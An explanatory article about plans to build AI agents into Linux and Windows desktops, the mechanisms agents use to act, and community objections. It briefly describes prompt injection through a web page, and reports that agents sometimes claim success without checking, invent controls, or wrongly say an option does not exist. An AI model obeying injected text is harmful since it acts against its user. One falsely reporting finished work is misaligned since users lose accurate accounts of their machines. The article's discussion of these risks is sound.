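# AI agents built into desktop environments: the proposals and the objections to letting AI act on the operating system

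## What a desktop environment is and how an AI agent can act on it

A desktop environment is the software that gives a computer its windows, panels, settings and file manager. Many Linux machines use GNOME or KDE Plasma, and Windows has its own, the Windows shell. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, carries them out through other software, and feeds the results back to the model until it signals that the task is done. Microsoft, Canonical (the company behind Ubuntu Linux) and some contributors to the free-software desktops have proposed building agents into the desktop, so that a person could ask the computer to change a setting, tidy a folder or repair a fault. Many users do not want this. An agent can reach the machine in several ways, and how much it could break depends on which one it uses.

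### The layers of a desktop computer

The lowest layer is the kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and allocates memory, disk space and network access. A program must request access from the kernel to open a file, and whether it gets access depends largely on the user account it runs under. An account can freely change its own documents and preferences, but changing system files or another person's files takes administrator rights, and the computer normally requires a password or confirmation first.

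When a user logs in, a desktop session starts under that user's account. It includes the program that draws the windows and passes on keystrokes, the panels, the settings service and the file manager. Applications such as a browser or a word processor run inside the session. On a conventional desktop, most of them can read and delete anything the user can, whether or not they need to. Security engineers call this ambient authority. An agent installed like any other application has the same power unless a sandbox limits it.

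### The agent loop

A language model alone produces only text. The computer scientist Andrew Ng explains in *Agents on the Desktop* that developers turn it into an agent by writing functions for jobs like opening files, searching the web or sending messages. They give the model the list of functions, set permissions, and let it choose which function to use and when. Each structured request from the model to run a function is a tool call. Ng adds that most practical systems outside programming have so far followed steps that developers fixed in advance, because that was more reliable. Letting the model choose the next step has only recently become a workable alternative.

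Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, its instructions for developers who want Claude models to operate a desktop, describes the loop. The model receives the user's request and a list of 17 tools, including ones that take a screenshot, click and type. It replies with a tool call, such as a left click at given coordinates. The developer's program performs the click and sends back the result, and the model replies again. The loop stops when the model replies without a tool call or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Nobody has to approve the actions along the way. The model may also put several actions in one reply, so Anthropic advises developers who want a human to confirm important steps to put the check before each action.

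The model receives whatever the tools return as input, alongside the user's own words. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise a pancake recipe from a web page that also tells AI assistants to finish with a joke about penguins. If the agent adds the joke, it has followed a prompt injection, which is text in a file, web page or message that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. The joke is harmless, but a line asking the agent to send off a document would work in the same way. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions. The company trains its models to resist such commands and scans screenshots for suspicious text, but it still tells developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data.

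### Three degrees of integration

People use "AI in the desktop" to mean at least three things. The most limited is a chatbot in a window. It takes what the user types or drags into it and returns text or pictures, and the user decides what to do with them.

A desktop can also offer a model to all its applications as a system service, as it does with fonts and spell-checking. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025), a set of announcements for developers, describes models included with Windows that any application can call to sharpen low-resolution video or generate an image. These models run on the user's computer, which is known as local inference. The model returns a result to the application and changes nothing else on the machine.

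Other agents act on files, settings and programs. The same announcements introduce one component that lets agents find and organise local files and another that lets them adjust Windows settings. Most of the dispute is about agents of this kind, because their mistakes can directly change a setting or remove a folder, whereas a wrong answer in a chat window does nothing until somebody acts on it.

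### "Fix my Wi-Fi"

A laptop's browser has stopped loading pages, and its owner types "fix my Wi-Fi" to an agent. Someone may have switched the radio off, either in software or with a physical switch. The laptop may have failed to rejoin a known network, or it may be on a hotel network that requires a login through a web page. The address of the DNS server, which translates site names into network addresses, may be wrong. An agent whose model runs on a remote server cannot start unless the laptop has another connection, so this example assumes that it has one or that the model is local.

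### Working the screen

The agent can operate the desktop the way the owner would. It takes a screenshot, finds the network icon, sends a simulated click to that spot and takes another screenshot to look for the Wi-Fi switch. The main attraction of this method is that applications need no special support for agents. The agent can change anything a person could change with the same mouse and keyboard, including by opening a terminal and typing commands.

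But it receives only a picture. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026), in *Tactile*, point out that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without revealing whether the word belongs to a button, whether the button is enabled, or what should change once someone presses it. A Wi-Fi switch poses the same problem. This leads to the usual failures. Anthropic lists clicks that land just beside small targets, and clicks that all miss in one direction because the developer's program did not convert between screenshot size and screen size. Claude also sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. An agent might flip the switch, overlook a password prompt in a corner, and report the Wi-Fi as fixed.

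An agent's work can look about right in screenshots even when it contains errors. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, ran agents on 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications and then checked the state of the application instead of its appearance. They describe agents typing two entries into one spreadsheet cell when the task called for two neighbouring cells, or formatting the wrong selection.

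On Linux, screen control also depends on the display system. Under X11, the older one, programs could simulate input without the user learning which program had sent it. Under Wayland, the current system, control belongs to the compositor, the program that draws the windows and distributes keystrokes and clicks. In *KDE support for Compute Use by AI Agents?*, a thread on KDE's forum, a user who had moved to Wayland complained that automating the mouse and keyboard had become more limited and buggier, and wondered whether AI agents might now give developers a stronger reason to improve it. One participant answered, "AI is NEVER the answer." Another doubted that agents added a reason, because an AI that can read images needs only a view of the screen and control of the mouse and keyboard, which remote-desktop protocols already provide. The same participant said, however, that no common protocol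 lets a tool move a window, so its developer has to write separate code for GNOME, for KDE and for a further family of compositors.

The remote-desktop mechanism involves the user's consent. Hutterer explains in *libei integrations in the XDG RemoteDesktop and InputCapture portals* that a program first asks for permission through a portal, a standard go-between that works on any desktop that implements it. The compositor then decides which simulated devices the program gets and when it may use them. According to Flatpak's *Remote Desktop*, the reference for this portal, starting a session typically brings up a dialog. The permission does not persist by default, but it can last while the program runs or until the user revokes it. So once the user agrees, an agent on a current Linux desktop can click through to a Wi-Fi switch, though the permission covers the mouse and keyboard rather than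 that switch in particular.

### Reading the accessibility tree

Desktops already describe their on-screen controls in a form that software can read, called the accessibility tree. It was made for screen readers, the programs that speak an interface aloud for blind people. Windows builds the tree through a framework named UI Automation. The Linux equivalent is AT-SPI, which Ubuntu's *AT-SPI DBus XML interfaces* places at the core of the accessibility stack. AT-SPI runs over D-Bus, the message system Linux programs use to call one another's functions. *AT SPI2* describes each application's controls as a tree of D-Bus addresses.

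*LUMOS* (Thota, 2026) gives an example from the Windows text editor Notepad. The agent receives a line of text that identifies element A2 as a document named "Text editor" and gives its contents ("hello") and its position on the screen. The model can then send a command to type into A2 without working out where to click. For the Wi-Fi switch, the entry would give a role (switch), a name (Wi-Fi), a state (off) and an action (toggle). The agent requests the action and reads the state again. If the state is still "off", the repair has failed, and the agent can detect this without interpreting a screenshot.

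The agent can change roughly what the visible controls can change. The weak point is the description, which application developers supply and often neglect. Liu and colleagues warn of trees that are incomplete, stale or misleading, and of areas such as drawing canvases and remote desktops for which there may be nothing useful to read. Trees can also be very large, and reading them takes time at every step. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) cites one design that cuts the tree off at a fixed length to fit it into the model's input, so the agent cannot tell that a control beyond the cut, such as the Wi-Fi switch, exists.

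Liu and colleagues built a layer that tries the tree first, then text recognition, then plain screenshots, and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a set of Mac tasks. Codex's success rate rose from 41% to 50%, so it still failed half the tasks. The rate rose from 45% to 55% on tasks whose key controls had good descriptions, and from 28% to 33% on the others.

Agents also have difficulty with controls that stay hidden until someone opens a menu. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had eight blind people use an agent on their own Windows computers for three weeks and collected 1,258 commands. The agent received both the tree and a screenshot. Using GPT-5, it completed 52.5% of the commands, but that model dates from 2025 and its score should not be taken to represent current ones. In about a quarter of the unsuccessful attempts, the agent acted on something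 that wasn't in the interface, such as a control whose name it had invented. In about a fifth, it failed to find a control behind an intermediate menu or dialog. When asked for custom margins in Word, it reported that Word had no such option. A DNS setting two dialogs deep in a network panel is the kind of setting such an agent would miss.

### Calling the system directly

The agent can also bypass the graphical interface. Many Linux desktops manage their network connections with a service called NetworkManager, which other programs can query and instruct over D-Bus. The agent can read exact values for whether the software and hardware switches for Wi-Fi are on. A connectivity check can show that a login page is intercepting the traffic, a problem that turning Wi-Fi off and on would not fix. The agent can then switch the radio on, tell the service to join a known network, or replace the DNS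 settings. For operations that need authorisation, the agent can check in advance whether it may proceed, must authenticate first, or is not allowed to proceed.

The same precision also lets an agent do harm. One method in this interface shuts down every network connection on the machine, including wired ones. Another puts the whole service to sleep. Its developers write that users and programs should not call that method directly, but an agent that has read only the list of methods will not know this. If the model runs on a remote server, calling either method by mistake also cuts the agent off from the model it needs to fix the problem. An agent can guard against this by first creating a NetworkManager checkpoint, which automatically restores the earlier configuration after a set number of seconds.

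Windows is getting a version of this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets applications offer tools and data to AI agents. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024. Microsoft calls its MCP components agent connectors, and the two built-in ones cover File Explorer and System Settings. The settings connector is meant for tasks like switching to dark mode or troubleshooting a fault. Agents find connectors in a registry on the computer, and their calls pass through a gateway that verifies the caller, enforces permissions and keeps a log. All of it is off until the user turns it on, and Microsoft still labels parts of the documentation as prerelease. An agent can use a connector only for tasks that someone has written a function for, so if there is no function for DNS, the agent has to use another method or give up.

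An agent can also use the command line, which has no such list. The agent writes commands, reads the text that comes back, and can run whatever the user's account is allowed to run. In *KDE support for Compute Use by AI Agents?*, a network engineer who uses two coding agents on KDE reports that they manage without any special support from the desktop, going through files and communicating with whatever services they can reach. The engineer also advises others to put such agents in a sandbox. To fix the Wi-Fi fault, the agent might conclude that the saved network profile is corrupt and delete it along with the stored password, possibly without any change on the screen.

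Direct access is faster than working through the screen. Wei and colleagues compared the two on 343 tasks that suited both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 141 seconds per task through the command line and 622 seconds through the screen, but it succeeded less often through the command line, at 67% against 73%. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) traces much of that kind of deficit to missing skills, the ready-made procedures that a command-line agent draws on. On its matched tasks, the best screen agent passed 59% and the best command-line agent 48%. After the researchers filled gaps in the skills, the command-line figure rose to 69%. By November 2026, according to *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026), the strongest agents did about equally well through the screen and through programming interfaces. That paper's own comparison used navigation and image-marking tasks, so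 it is only indirect evidence about repairing a network connection.

An agent with several ways to act on a desktop may not choose the one its designers prefer. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) starts from the finding that even strong models used MCP tools in only 36.3% of tasks on a desktop benchmark that offered them alongside screen control. Giving an agent a carefully chosen set of connectors does not confine it to them if it can still use the mouse and the terminal.

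## What has been proposed, and the reasons given

The plans for AI on the desktop range from dictation to agents that would repair a network connection on request. By early December 2026, Canonical had released dictation software and a collection of local models, and Microsoft had released a preview of its agent connectors. Most of the rest existed only as roadmaps, forum threads and mock-ups. Supporters cite accessibility, ease of use, efficiency and the need to control agents that people already run. These reasons do not all support the same kind of software, since better dictation, for example, does not require a model that can delete files.

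### Canonical's implicit and explicit features

In *The future of AI in Ubuntu*, a forum post from April 2026, Jon Seager, who leads Ubuntu engineering at Canonical, divides AI features into two kinds. Implicit features use a model to improve something the system already does, so people need not learn a new way of working. The main examples are speech-to-text and text-to-speech, which Seager regards as accessibility features that happen to work much better with AI. Explicit features are new and visibly about AI, such as writing a document, compiling a daily news briefing or troubleshooting a fault. Agents are explicit features, and Seager accepts that Canonical must confine them well enough to prevent unwanted side effects.

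The division depends on what users notice, which is a poor guide to what the software can change. KDE contributors have proposed a helper that runs in the background and labels saved screenshots as receipts or notes. It would probably count as implicit by Seager's definition, yet it writes to the files' attributes without asking each time. A chat window that only answers questions is explicit and changes nothing. Someone worried about lost files needs to know what a feature can write to, and that can vary widely within either group.

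After many users objected to the post, Jon Seager added several commitments in the same thread. The AI features would first appear as an opt-in preview in Ubuntu 26.10, the October 2026 release. Later releases would ask during initial setup whether the user wants them. The features would run models locally by default, and anyone who preferred a remote model would have to configure it and supply credentials. Seager ruled out a single switch for turning off all AI, because people install software on Ubuntu in too many different ways for such a switch to work as promised. Users could instead remove the packages that contain the features.

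### Dictation and the argument from accessibility

The first result was Myna, a dictation program that Canonical announced in June 2026 and released as a technology preview on 12 October. It works on Ubuntu 24.04, 26.04 and 26.10 under GNOME with Wayland, according to *Try Myna speech-to-text on Ubuntu Desktop* (jibel, 2026). OMG! Ubuntu (2026), a news site that tried an early build, reports that Myna loads a speech model and waits for a keyboard shortcut. It then passes microphone audio to the model and puts the resulting text into the active text field. A small GNOME extension shows when it is listening.

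Myna's speech model runs on the user's own machine. In Ubuntu's *Introducing Myna*, the developers say that the program processes audio in memory and then discards it, and that it needs no internet connection once the user has installed a model. They exclude voice commands and desktop control from the first version.

Myna only transcribes speech, so it is not an agent, although Canonical (2026) calls it a "speech-to-text agent" in its announcement of Ubuntu 26.10. Its typical mistake is a wrong word on the screen, which the user can see and correct. Canonical intends to include it by default as the 28.04 release approaches, and describes it as a first step towards a desktop where people say what they want to achieve. In the company's example, a developer asks for help with failing tests, and Ubuntu would analyse the results, find the relevant code and set up a workspace with the right tools.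 A program that does this needs permission to read files and open applications of its own choosing, which gives it much more power than permission to type what somebody has just said.

An earlier KDE proposal, Gravier's *AI/LLM assistant integration* from June 2024, also gave accessibility as its first reason. Gravier suggested that a built-in assistant would help people who have difficulty with a mouse, a keyboard or a screen. It could launch the games program Steam or change the wallpaper when asked aloud, and could ask for administrator rights. KDE's community can vote on a proposed goal only if someone volunteers to champion it, and this one listed no champion. One person replied that a Macintosh had offered voice control in 1993 without any AI. Gravier answered that such systems accept only prepared commands for prepared actions.

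Voice access covers several different needs. Someone who finds typing painful may need only dictation, while someone who cannot use a mouse also needs to operate buttons and menus. Software with a fixed list of commands can do much of that. KDE's 2026 proposal "Make Plasma smart" would make this older approach somewhat more flexible by using a small local model to match a spoken phrase to one of the actions Plasma already offers over D-Bus. The model could pick the wrong action, but it could not string together a series of steps that nobody had planned.

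The first argument for a full agent is that it could handle requests that no list made in advance would cover, such as finding an option in an application whose controls are poorly described. The study of blind Windows users by Kodandaram and colleagues suggests that people want this kind of help, though the agent often failed to give it. Blind users can't see that an agent has clicked the wrong button and have to find out some other way, so the users who stand to gain most from an agent may also be the least able to catch its errors.

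Myna does not yet serve everyone the accessibility argument is meant to help. In the announcement thread, a Windows user with a physical disability who relies heavily on speech recognition wrote that starting and stopping by voice was very important. Ubuntu's developers replied that the first version would have no wake word, a spoken phrase that turns listening on, but that a later one might. According to OpenNET's *Разработчики Ubuntu начали тестирование системы распознавания речи Myna* (2026), a Russian news report, users of the preview don't have to hold a key down. They press a shortcut once to start and again to stop, and can have Myna switch itself off after a period of silence. But a person who cannot press keys at all still needs some other aid to start it. A wake word would remove that need, and it requires only speech recognition.

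### One model for many applications

Canonical has also finished a way to install models. Its package format, the snap, normally runs a program inside a sandbox. Canonical's *Introducing silicon-optimized inference snaps* (2025) announced snaps that contain AI models. It explained that a well-known model comes in many sizes and compressed forms, each suited to particular hardware, and that an ordinary user can hardly be expected to know which to choose. An inference snap detects the machine's hardware and installs the best match, so the user needs only one command. Ubuntu's *Inference Snaps* adds that each one gives application developers a standard local interface, through which a chatbot or a photo editor can send requests to the model.

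Most of these models have open weights, meaning anyone can download and run them. Seager concedes that this is less transparent than open-source developers are used to. Canonical says it will therefore consider a model's licence terms as well as whether its weights are available.

In 2026, Tom, a member of GNOME's forum, asked whether GNOME had any plans for a similar service shared across the free desktops. *Local AI models as shared desktop infrastructure*, Tom's post, points out that each application currently supplies its own AI models or software. The photo manager digiKam has a face-recognition engine, dictation tools bundle the speech model Whisper, and chat applications pull in Ollama, a program for running language models. Users may download the same multi-gigabyte files more than once. Applications in Flatpak, a sandboxed package format common on Linux, also have to request broad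 access to the graphics processor, which weakens the sandbox.

Tom's examples come from the large commercial platforms. Apple supplies a model with its operating system and gives applications a stable interface to it. Google's Android, which is mainly a phone system, manages models centrally through a service called AICore. On these platforms an application requests a capability, such as summarising a note, and the system chooses and maintains the model. Apple's desktop search box, Spotlight, also lets people act on a result from the search window. Sneddon (2026), in *Canonical engineer mocks up an Ubuntu launcher that uses AI*, considers Spotlight more capable than the launcher Canonical was then sketching. None of these components needs to choose its own sequence of actions.

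Sharing a model saves space only when applications need the same one. If three programs each carry the same five-gigabyte language model, one shared copy saves ten gigabytes. But a photo manager that recognises faces, a dictation tool and a program that summarises notes may need three different models. The stronger reasons for a shared service are maintenance and security. One service can keep the models up to date and tune them to the hardware. It can also use the graphics processor on behalf of sandboxed applications, which would otherwise each have to request access.

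A service of this kind gives AI no new power over the machine, but the same model can drive an agent once a program gives it tools. Seager notes that recent models small enough to run locally, such as Gemma 4 and a version of Qwen 3.6, can make tool calls to search the web, work with files and troubleshoot a running system. A desktop could still offer the model to every application without giving it any tools. A user who objects to agents has little safety reason to object to that arrangement.

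### Making a complicated system usable

Canonical calls its plans for agents the "context-aware desktop". Ubuntu (2026) lists it in a June roadmap as one of four goals for 28.04, the long-term support release due in April 2028. The desktop would work out what a person is trying to achieve and help by combining information from applications, system services and the desktop itself. The roadmap rejects the idea of a chat window bolted onto the side. In December, according to heise online's *Ubuntu-Entwicklungschef im Interview* (2026), Seager was still confident that the desktop of the future would be intelligent and context-sensitive without needing the cloud.

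Seager argues that Linux has become very capable but remains hard to use, because different people wrote its parts to solve their own problems and fitting those parts together has always been difficult. An agent that knows how they fit could make Linux usable for many more people. Seager imagines asking a computer to troubleshoot its Wi-Fi, or to set up a website for hosting code that is configured, secured and reachable over an encrypted connection. Gravier made much the same case for KDE, whose main attraction is how much users can adjust. Every new feature adds more settings, and an assistant could find the right one.

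The closest thing to a working version is a mock-up of a launcher, published in October 2026 by Didier Roche, an engineer on Canonical's desktop team. It plays through simulated tasks. In one, Sneddon writes, the user finds a picture and asks the AI to make it the wallpaper and match the system's accent colour to it. In another, the AI suggests applications that can open an e-book, with buttons to install them. In a third, the AI turns items from the clipboard history into an itinerary for the calendar.

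Roche followed this on 24 November with Ubuntu's *Beyond a launcher* (2026), which shows working code and promises a first installable version in January 2027. That version will cover fundamentals such as finding files and starting applications quickly, with more advanced abilities to come later. All AI features will be opt-in, and the default installation will not include the models. The developers prioritize local models over outside services and intend to isolate the components so that an agent cannot compromise the rest of the system.

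The simulated tasks are a fair test of the usability argument, with mixed results. Sneddon (2026), in *Ubuntu details plans for a new AI-powered desktop launcher*, objects that typing a request to change the wallpaper takes more effort than right-clicking the picture and choosing the command. It also makes the computer do more work. Sneddon finds the itinerary task more convincing because doing it by hand means copying several items into a calendar one at a time. An agent can save a good deal of effort when the task has many steps or the user has no idea what is wrong, but it saves little when the user already knows where the control is.

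Diagnosis is much of the work an agent could save someone with a Wi-Fi fault. An agent with read-only access could find that the DNS server address is wrong, explain this and open the right settings page, leaving the person to make the change. Seager makes a similar distinction for servers, where well-run organisations already separate observation from action. Ubuntu would let agents analyse a system without altering it, give them narrow permissions for particular actions, and record what they decided and did. On a desktop, read-only analysis alone would meet much of the need that supporters describe. It would help much less with setting up a code-hosting site, because the advice might run to dozens of steps and carrying them out is most of the work.

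Canonical is also simplifying Ubuntu by ordinary means. Its roadmap includes an application store that hides the differences between package formats, clearer choices of hardware drivers, and an installer with safe defaults for partitioning the disk. These changes help everyone who runs into the problems they fix, including people who would never think to ask an agent. A confusing settings page is thus a better reason to fix the page than to add an agent that can operate it. An agent is more useful when there are too many possible combinations for any designer to plan for, as is often the case when someone is repairing a fault.

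KDE's "Make Plasma smart", a 2026 candidate for the community's goals, describes how a desktop could use context without a large language model. The first draft stated that none of it should need one, and the final text keeps to that principle for its basic features. Plasma already lets people separate their work into "Activities", and its search box could rank results by the current Activity, so that a search during work hours brings up slides before holiday photos. If someone regularly opens a document, a web page and a contact in the same session, Plasma could record a link between them and offer the other two when the user searches for one. Each application would keep the data it manages, and the search box would query the applications in turn.

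In this design, small models would do limited jobs, such as recognising speech or labelling a screenshot. Users could also type a request like "Find the PDF John sent me yesterday". Such a search may return the wrong document, but it does not move or delete anything. The proposal would provide part of what Canonical means by context while leaving users to decide most actions themselves. It does not include repairing a network connection or setting up a server.

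Canonical's commitment to local models also limits its agents. Seager admits that models small enough for ordinary hardware cannot yet compete with larger ones on many tasks, but expects the gap to narrow as chips improve. The gap matters less for dictation, where Seager considers local models accurate and efficient, than for troubleshooting, which is harder and where a wrong step can make the fault worse. For many tasks, users may have to choose for now between an agent that keeps files on the machine and one more likely to succeed.

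### Agents that people already run

Microsoft notes that agents are coming to Windows whether or not the operating system supports them. Its November 2025 announcement names several, including Anthropic's Claude and the general-purpose agent Manus. The company argues that applications cannot provide the necessary security, consent and control by themselves, so the operating system must. Windows would give agents approved ways to access files and settings, and would apply the same rules to every agent that uses them.

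The approved routes are called agent connectors. A developer who writes one must declare the minimum capabilities it needs and package it with a trusted signature. By default, Windows registers only connectors that meet these requirements. The first time an agent tries to use someone's files or applications, Windows prompts the user for consent. Each agent has a settings page where the user can change its file access and choose its connectors. Agents run under their own accounts so that their actions can be distinguished from the user's in the log. Microsoft also announced a separate desktop, called Agent Workspace, for agents that operate ordinary software.

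Microsoft's examples show that it expects people to use agents for whole tasks, including sending the results to other people. Filing an expense report, it says, often takes a dozen steps and half an hour or more. An agent could do it from one sentence, using the File Explorer connector to find the receipts, extracting the amounts and submitting the claim. Manus could build a website from documents on the computer, and Claude could gather meeting notes and summarise a project. These examples are Microsoft's own descriptions of its and its partners' products, and it gives no measurements to support them.

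KDE's proposal includes a smaller counterpart, in which Plasma would publish a list of actions that outside programs, including AI tools, could find and call over D-Bus. These programs could see which windows are open, move the focus, manage notifications or get a list of relevant files. A participant in the 2024 discussion had already argued that KDE did not need to ship an assistant and should make it easy for others to build one. That person had tried to list the folders open in KDE's file manager and found no way to do it.

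The argument that agents need governing is hard to dismiss, since people are installing them anyway and an ordinary program can do whatever its user's account allows. It supports both limits on agents, such as separate accounts, permissions and logs, and new access for them, through ready-made functions for changing settings and organising files. An operating system could provide the limits without the new access, and without shipping its own agent. Microsoft's best reason for combining limits with new access is that a narrow function whose use is logged is safer than letting an agent click anywhere on the screen.

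That reason holds only if agents use the narrow function. Microsoft describes its security principles as conditions for using the new capabilities, so an agent that doesn't use those capabilities can still run as an ordinary program and issue commands in a terminal. The benchmark result on MCP tools showed that even models that can use either the tools or the screen often use the screen. The registry will improve safety more if Windows also restricts what agents can do outside it.

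Seager similarly argues that agents on Ubuntu servers should inherit the guardrails that already apply there. Administrators would then have to trust the guardrails more than the agent. This works well for a company with strict access controls and audit trails. But a home computer typically has one user, who owns every file and can approve every administrator request, and nobody reviews its logs. An agent there would inherit very few guardrails, so they would have to be added before the agent.

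Fedora, another Linux distribution, also expects AI to spread anyway. In May, Fedora (2026) used this to argue for an "AI Developer Desktop", a separate version of the system for programmers who want AI tools. The post's author, speaking for the project's leadership, expects that by 2028 most changes to the Linux kernel could involve AI assistance. The author argued that developers may come to depend on a few companies' remote models if Fedora stays out, and that by taking part it may help more-open models compete, running on hardware that contributors control. The author was unsure whether such models could catch up, and had not decided whether the desktop would be one of Fedora's main editions or a lesser variant.

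This is a case for giving programmers better tools, some of which will be agents that run commands. It contains no argument for letting an agent manage the settings and files of people who do not write software. The author wanted to keep AI away from users who do not want it. A separate version would do that more simply than an off switch, because the standard desktop would have no AI to turn off.

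## What users object to, in forum threads and surveys

A separate version of Fedora would suit people who only want AI kept off their own machines, but others objected to Fedora promoting AI at all. Forum threads about Ubuntu and KDE contain both kinds of objection. Some users fear that an agent will break their system, and a sandbox might reassure them. It would not address the objections of users who are angry about data centres, copyright or Microsoft.

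### Unpredictable behaviour and damage

In *AI in Fedora's future?*, a thread from early 2025, one participant asked above all that software work or fail "in a consistent way". An AI, this person wrote, might answer correctly one second and recommend eating a small rock every day the next. Another user replied that Fedora would probably add small specialised tools, and described using Goose, a client for language models, to design automation scripts and fix configuration files. A narrow task limits how much can go wrong, but it doesn't make the model's output repeatable, and one bad line in a configuration file can stop a program from starting.

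A critic of KDE's "Make Plasma smart" proposal expected "lots of unpredictable behaviour" from any operating system that tries to be smart. The final proposal partly addresses this by using fixed rules and simple statistics for its basic features, which are easier to test than a language model. But a search box that adapts to someone's habits will still return different results for the same words as those habits change, so people who want the same results every time may dislike it even if it works perfectly.

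The sharpest reaction on Ubuntu's forum was to Jon Seager's idea of asking a computer to set up a secure code-hosting site. One user in Canonical's thread called the idea "terrible" and said that letting a "black box" configure security-critical software was "a massive red flag". Seager's proposed guardrails can keep an agent away from unrelated files, but they help less with the assigned task, because an agent with permission to configure a web server can also configure it badly.

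Users tended to mention destructive actions only in general terms. In *Feature Request*, a 2026 thread proposing an AI assistant in KRunner, KDE's search and command box, one opponent wrote that AI in core components would be bloat at the very least and "in the worse case dangerous". The proposal's examples, which include "compress these files" and "convert this image to png", could cause damage if a program picked the wrong files or overwrote the original picture. Other participants suggested an optional extension, which would limit the risk to people who installed it.

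Some of these objections may fade if agents become more reliable. One user in the 2025 Fedora thread wrote that AI "makes too many mistakes" for an operating system but might be ready "down the road". Someone replied that Microsoft thought otherwise.

### Control and privacy

People who object to losing control often have no particular mistake in mind. A participant in the "Make Plasma smart" thread resented Windows and a television for acting as if they "know better than me". The proposal's author had already promised that anyone could disable the new features and keep a "normal dumb old" desktop. The critic was glad to learn that the plan did not depend on language models, but still wanted an "Off" switch, preferably off by default.

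A related worry is that people will stop learning how their computers work. In Canonical's original post, Seager accepted that relying too much on AI could hinder learning, and compared this to earlier worries about Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. But Seager had found language models excellent for learning. Both can be true, since a person can ask an agent to explain a network fault or just to fix it.

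One Ubuntu user did not want the computer's logs "permanently recorded in the cloud", and reasoned that a machine too weak to run a model would have to use a remote one. Seager replied in Canonical's thread that there was no plan to send logs to the cloud, because models would run locally by default. The owner of a weak machine would then have to choose between using a remote service and doing without the feature.

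Users may still object when all the data stays on the computer. A participant in the KDE thread expected people to ask how to make sure that a history of their activity "isn't even stored", so that malware could not steal it. Contributors answered that Plasma would create no central database, that much of this history already exists on the machine, and that users could disable individual parts. This only partly addresses the concern, because Plasma needs some record of what was open and when to link a document to a web page that someone often opens with it. Spreading that record over several existing stores avoids creating one obvious target, but malware running under the user's account may be able to read them all. Users with this concern need a way to stop the recording and delete what is already stored.

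Others distrust the companies more than the software. Recall, a Windows feature, saves images of the screen so that users can search them later. A Fedora user noted Microsoft's assurance that this data stays on the computer, but predicted that the company would eventually change its mind. The same user was uneasy about Fedora's ties to Red Hat, a large software company. Another participant doubted that Red Hat would put a back door in its systems, given its role in infrastructure worldwide. Anyone can check what a program sends over the network today, but not what it will do after a future update. Open source code reduces this problem because outsiders can inspect each new version and distribute one without any unwanted change.

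### Defaults, and Linux as a refuge from Windows

One Ubuntu user wrote, "Seriously, can you not?" and asked that no AI run until users explicitly switched it on. Seager later met that request for Ubuntu 26.10 by committing to an opt-in preview. GamingOnLinux's *Canonical clarify their AI plans for Ubuntu Linux* (2026) called this "a sane plan" that suited both those who wanted the features and those who did not.

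The commitment did not end the complaints, partly because "default" can mean several things. In *Leave AI outside Ubuntu's future*, a later thread on the same forum, a user objected to "forcing AI by default" and was asked where this was happening. The user worried that novices might not notice AI features that came with the system. Another participant replied that software can be installed by default without running by default, and that the large models would not be on the installation disk. Someone else wanted the installer to ask about each AI package separately, with "no" as the preset answer, so that nobody would have to remove unwanted packages later.

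A defender of Canonical then asked why AI should get special treatment when the installer does not ask about the word processor, the browser or the calculator. Without a compelling reason, this person said, the request amounted to "because I don't want it". That is a fair challenge for dictation, but an agent that can change files can, by mistake, affect things the user never asked it to touch. This risk is a reason to ask before enabling any program with such powers, whether or not it contains AI, but it does not apply to dictation.

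Many objections were about why people had come to Linux more than about any particular feature. A participant in an earlier KDE thread, *Are there any plans for AI Assistant or AI Chat integration?*, wrote, "People are moving to Plasma to get away from this stuff." Several others said they had left Windows partly because of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, or to escape AI altogether. A longtime Ubuntu user was disappointed that Canonical was adding AI just as people were recommending Linux as an "AI-free landing space". OMG! Ubuntu considered the fear understandable given what had happened to Windows 11, but found no sign that Canonical meant to put AI everywhere.

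Jef Spaleta, the Fedora Project Leader, wrote in Fedora's May 2026 thread that there was "zero evidence" that AI drives users away from a distribution, and he asked critics for metrics. A contributor replied that both sides should have to provide data, but neither of them supplied figures. In his post, however, Spaleta also wrote that rebuilding Fedora's existing Workstation edition around AI would probably be inappropriate and would make users leave. The dispute was therefore about whether a separate AI edition would harm Fedora's reputation among people who never install it.

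In Fedora's thread, one supporter of the plan quoted the Open Source Definition, which forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, and argued that nobody may stop others from working on what interests them. The definition applies to software licences, though. It prevents a licence from banning use in AI research, but does not oblige a project to endorse every kind of software. The contributor who had asked for equal standards of evidence similarly noted that Fedora could provide an AI desktop without making it an official objective.

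The objections influenced Fedora's decision on its AI Developer Desktop Initiative. The project's governing Council approved the initiative on 6 May, subject to a short period for absent members to respond. Two members then blocked it by withdrawing their approval, according to It's FOSS's *Heavy Community Backlash Blocks Fedora's AI Developer Desktop Initiative*. One of them, Miro Hrončok, had assumed the proposal was uncontroversial because it only added something, but changed position after seeing the community's response.

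### Computing power, energy and training data

A user in *Leave AI outside Ubuntu's future* had tried a minimal installation of Ubuntu 26.04 and was impressed that it used only about 1 GiB of memory after starting. This user expected "all kinds of 'agents'" to ruin that by 28.04, and did not want to have to find and disable the programs responsible. Others pointed out that people often install Linux to keep an old computer useful. Seager had written that Ubuntu would not keep models running in the background for the sake of it, and another member of the forum expected the installer to check whether the hardware was suitable before offering a model. Once the software exists, these claims will be easy to test by comparing memory use, processor load and battery life with a feature on and off, as one KDE user suggested doing with the AI features in Firefox.

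Some users object to AI's energy use on environmental grounds. One KDE user wrote "Planet's on fire, y'all" and wanted the project to spend no significant money or effort on language models. Others argued that AI contradicted KDE Eco, the community's programme for sustainable software. In the "Make Plasma smart" thread, a participant replied that AI "does not begin and end" with language models and huge data centres, and gave chess programs and text recognition as examples that use little energy. Seager answered that new chips designed for AI would greatly reduce the power local models need.

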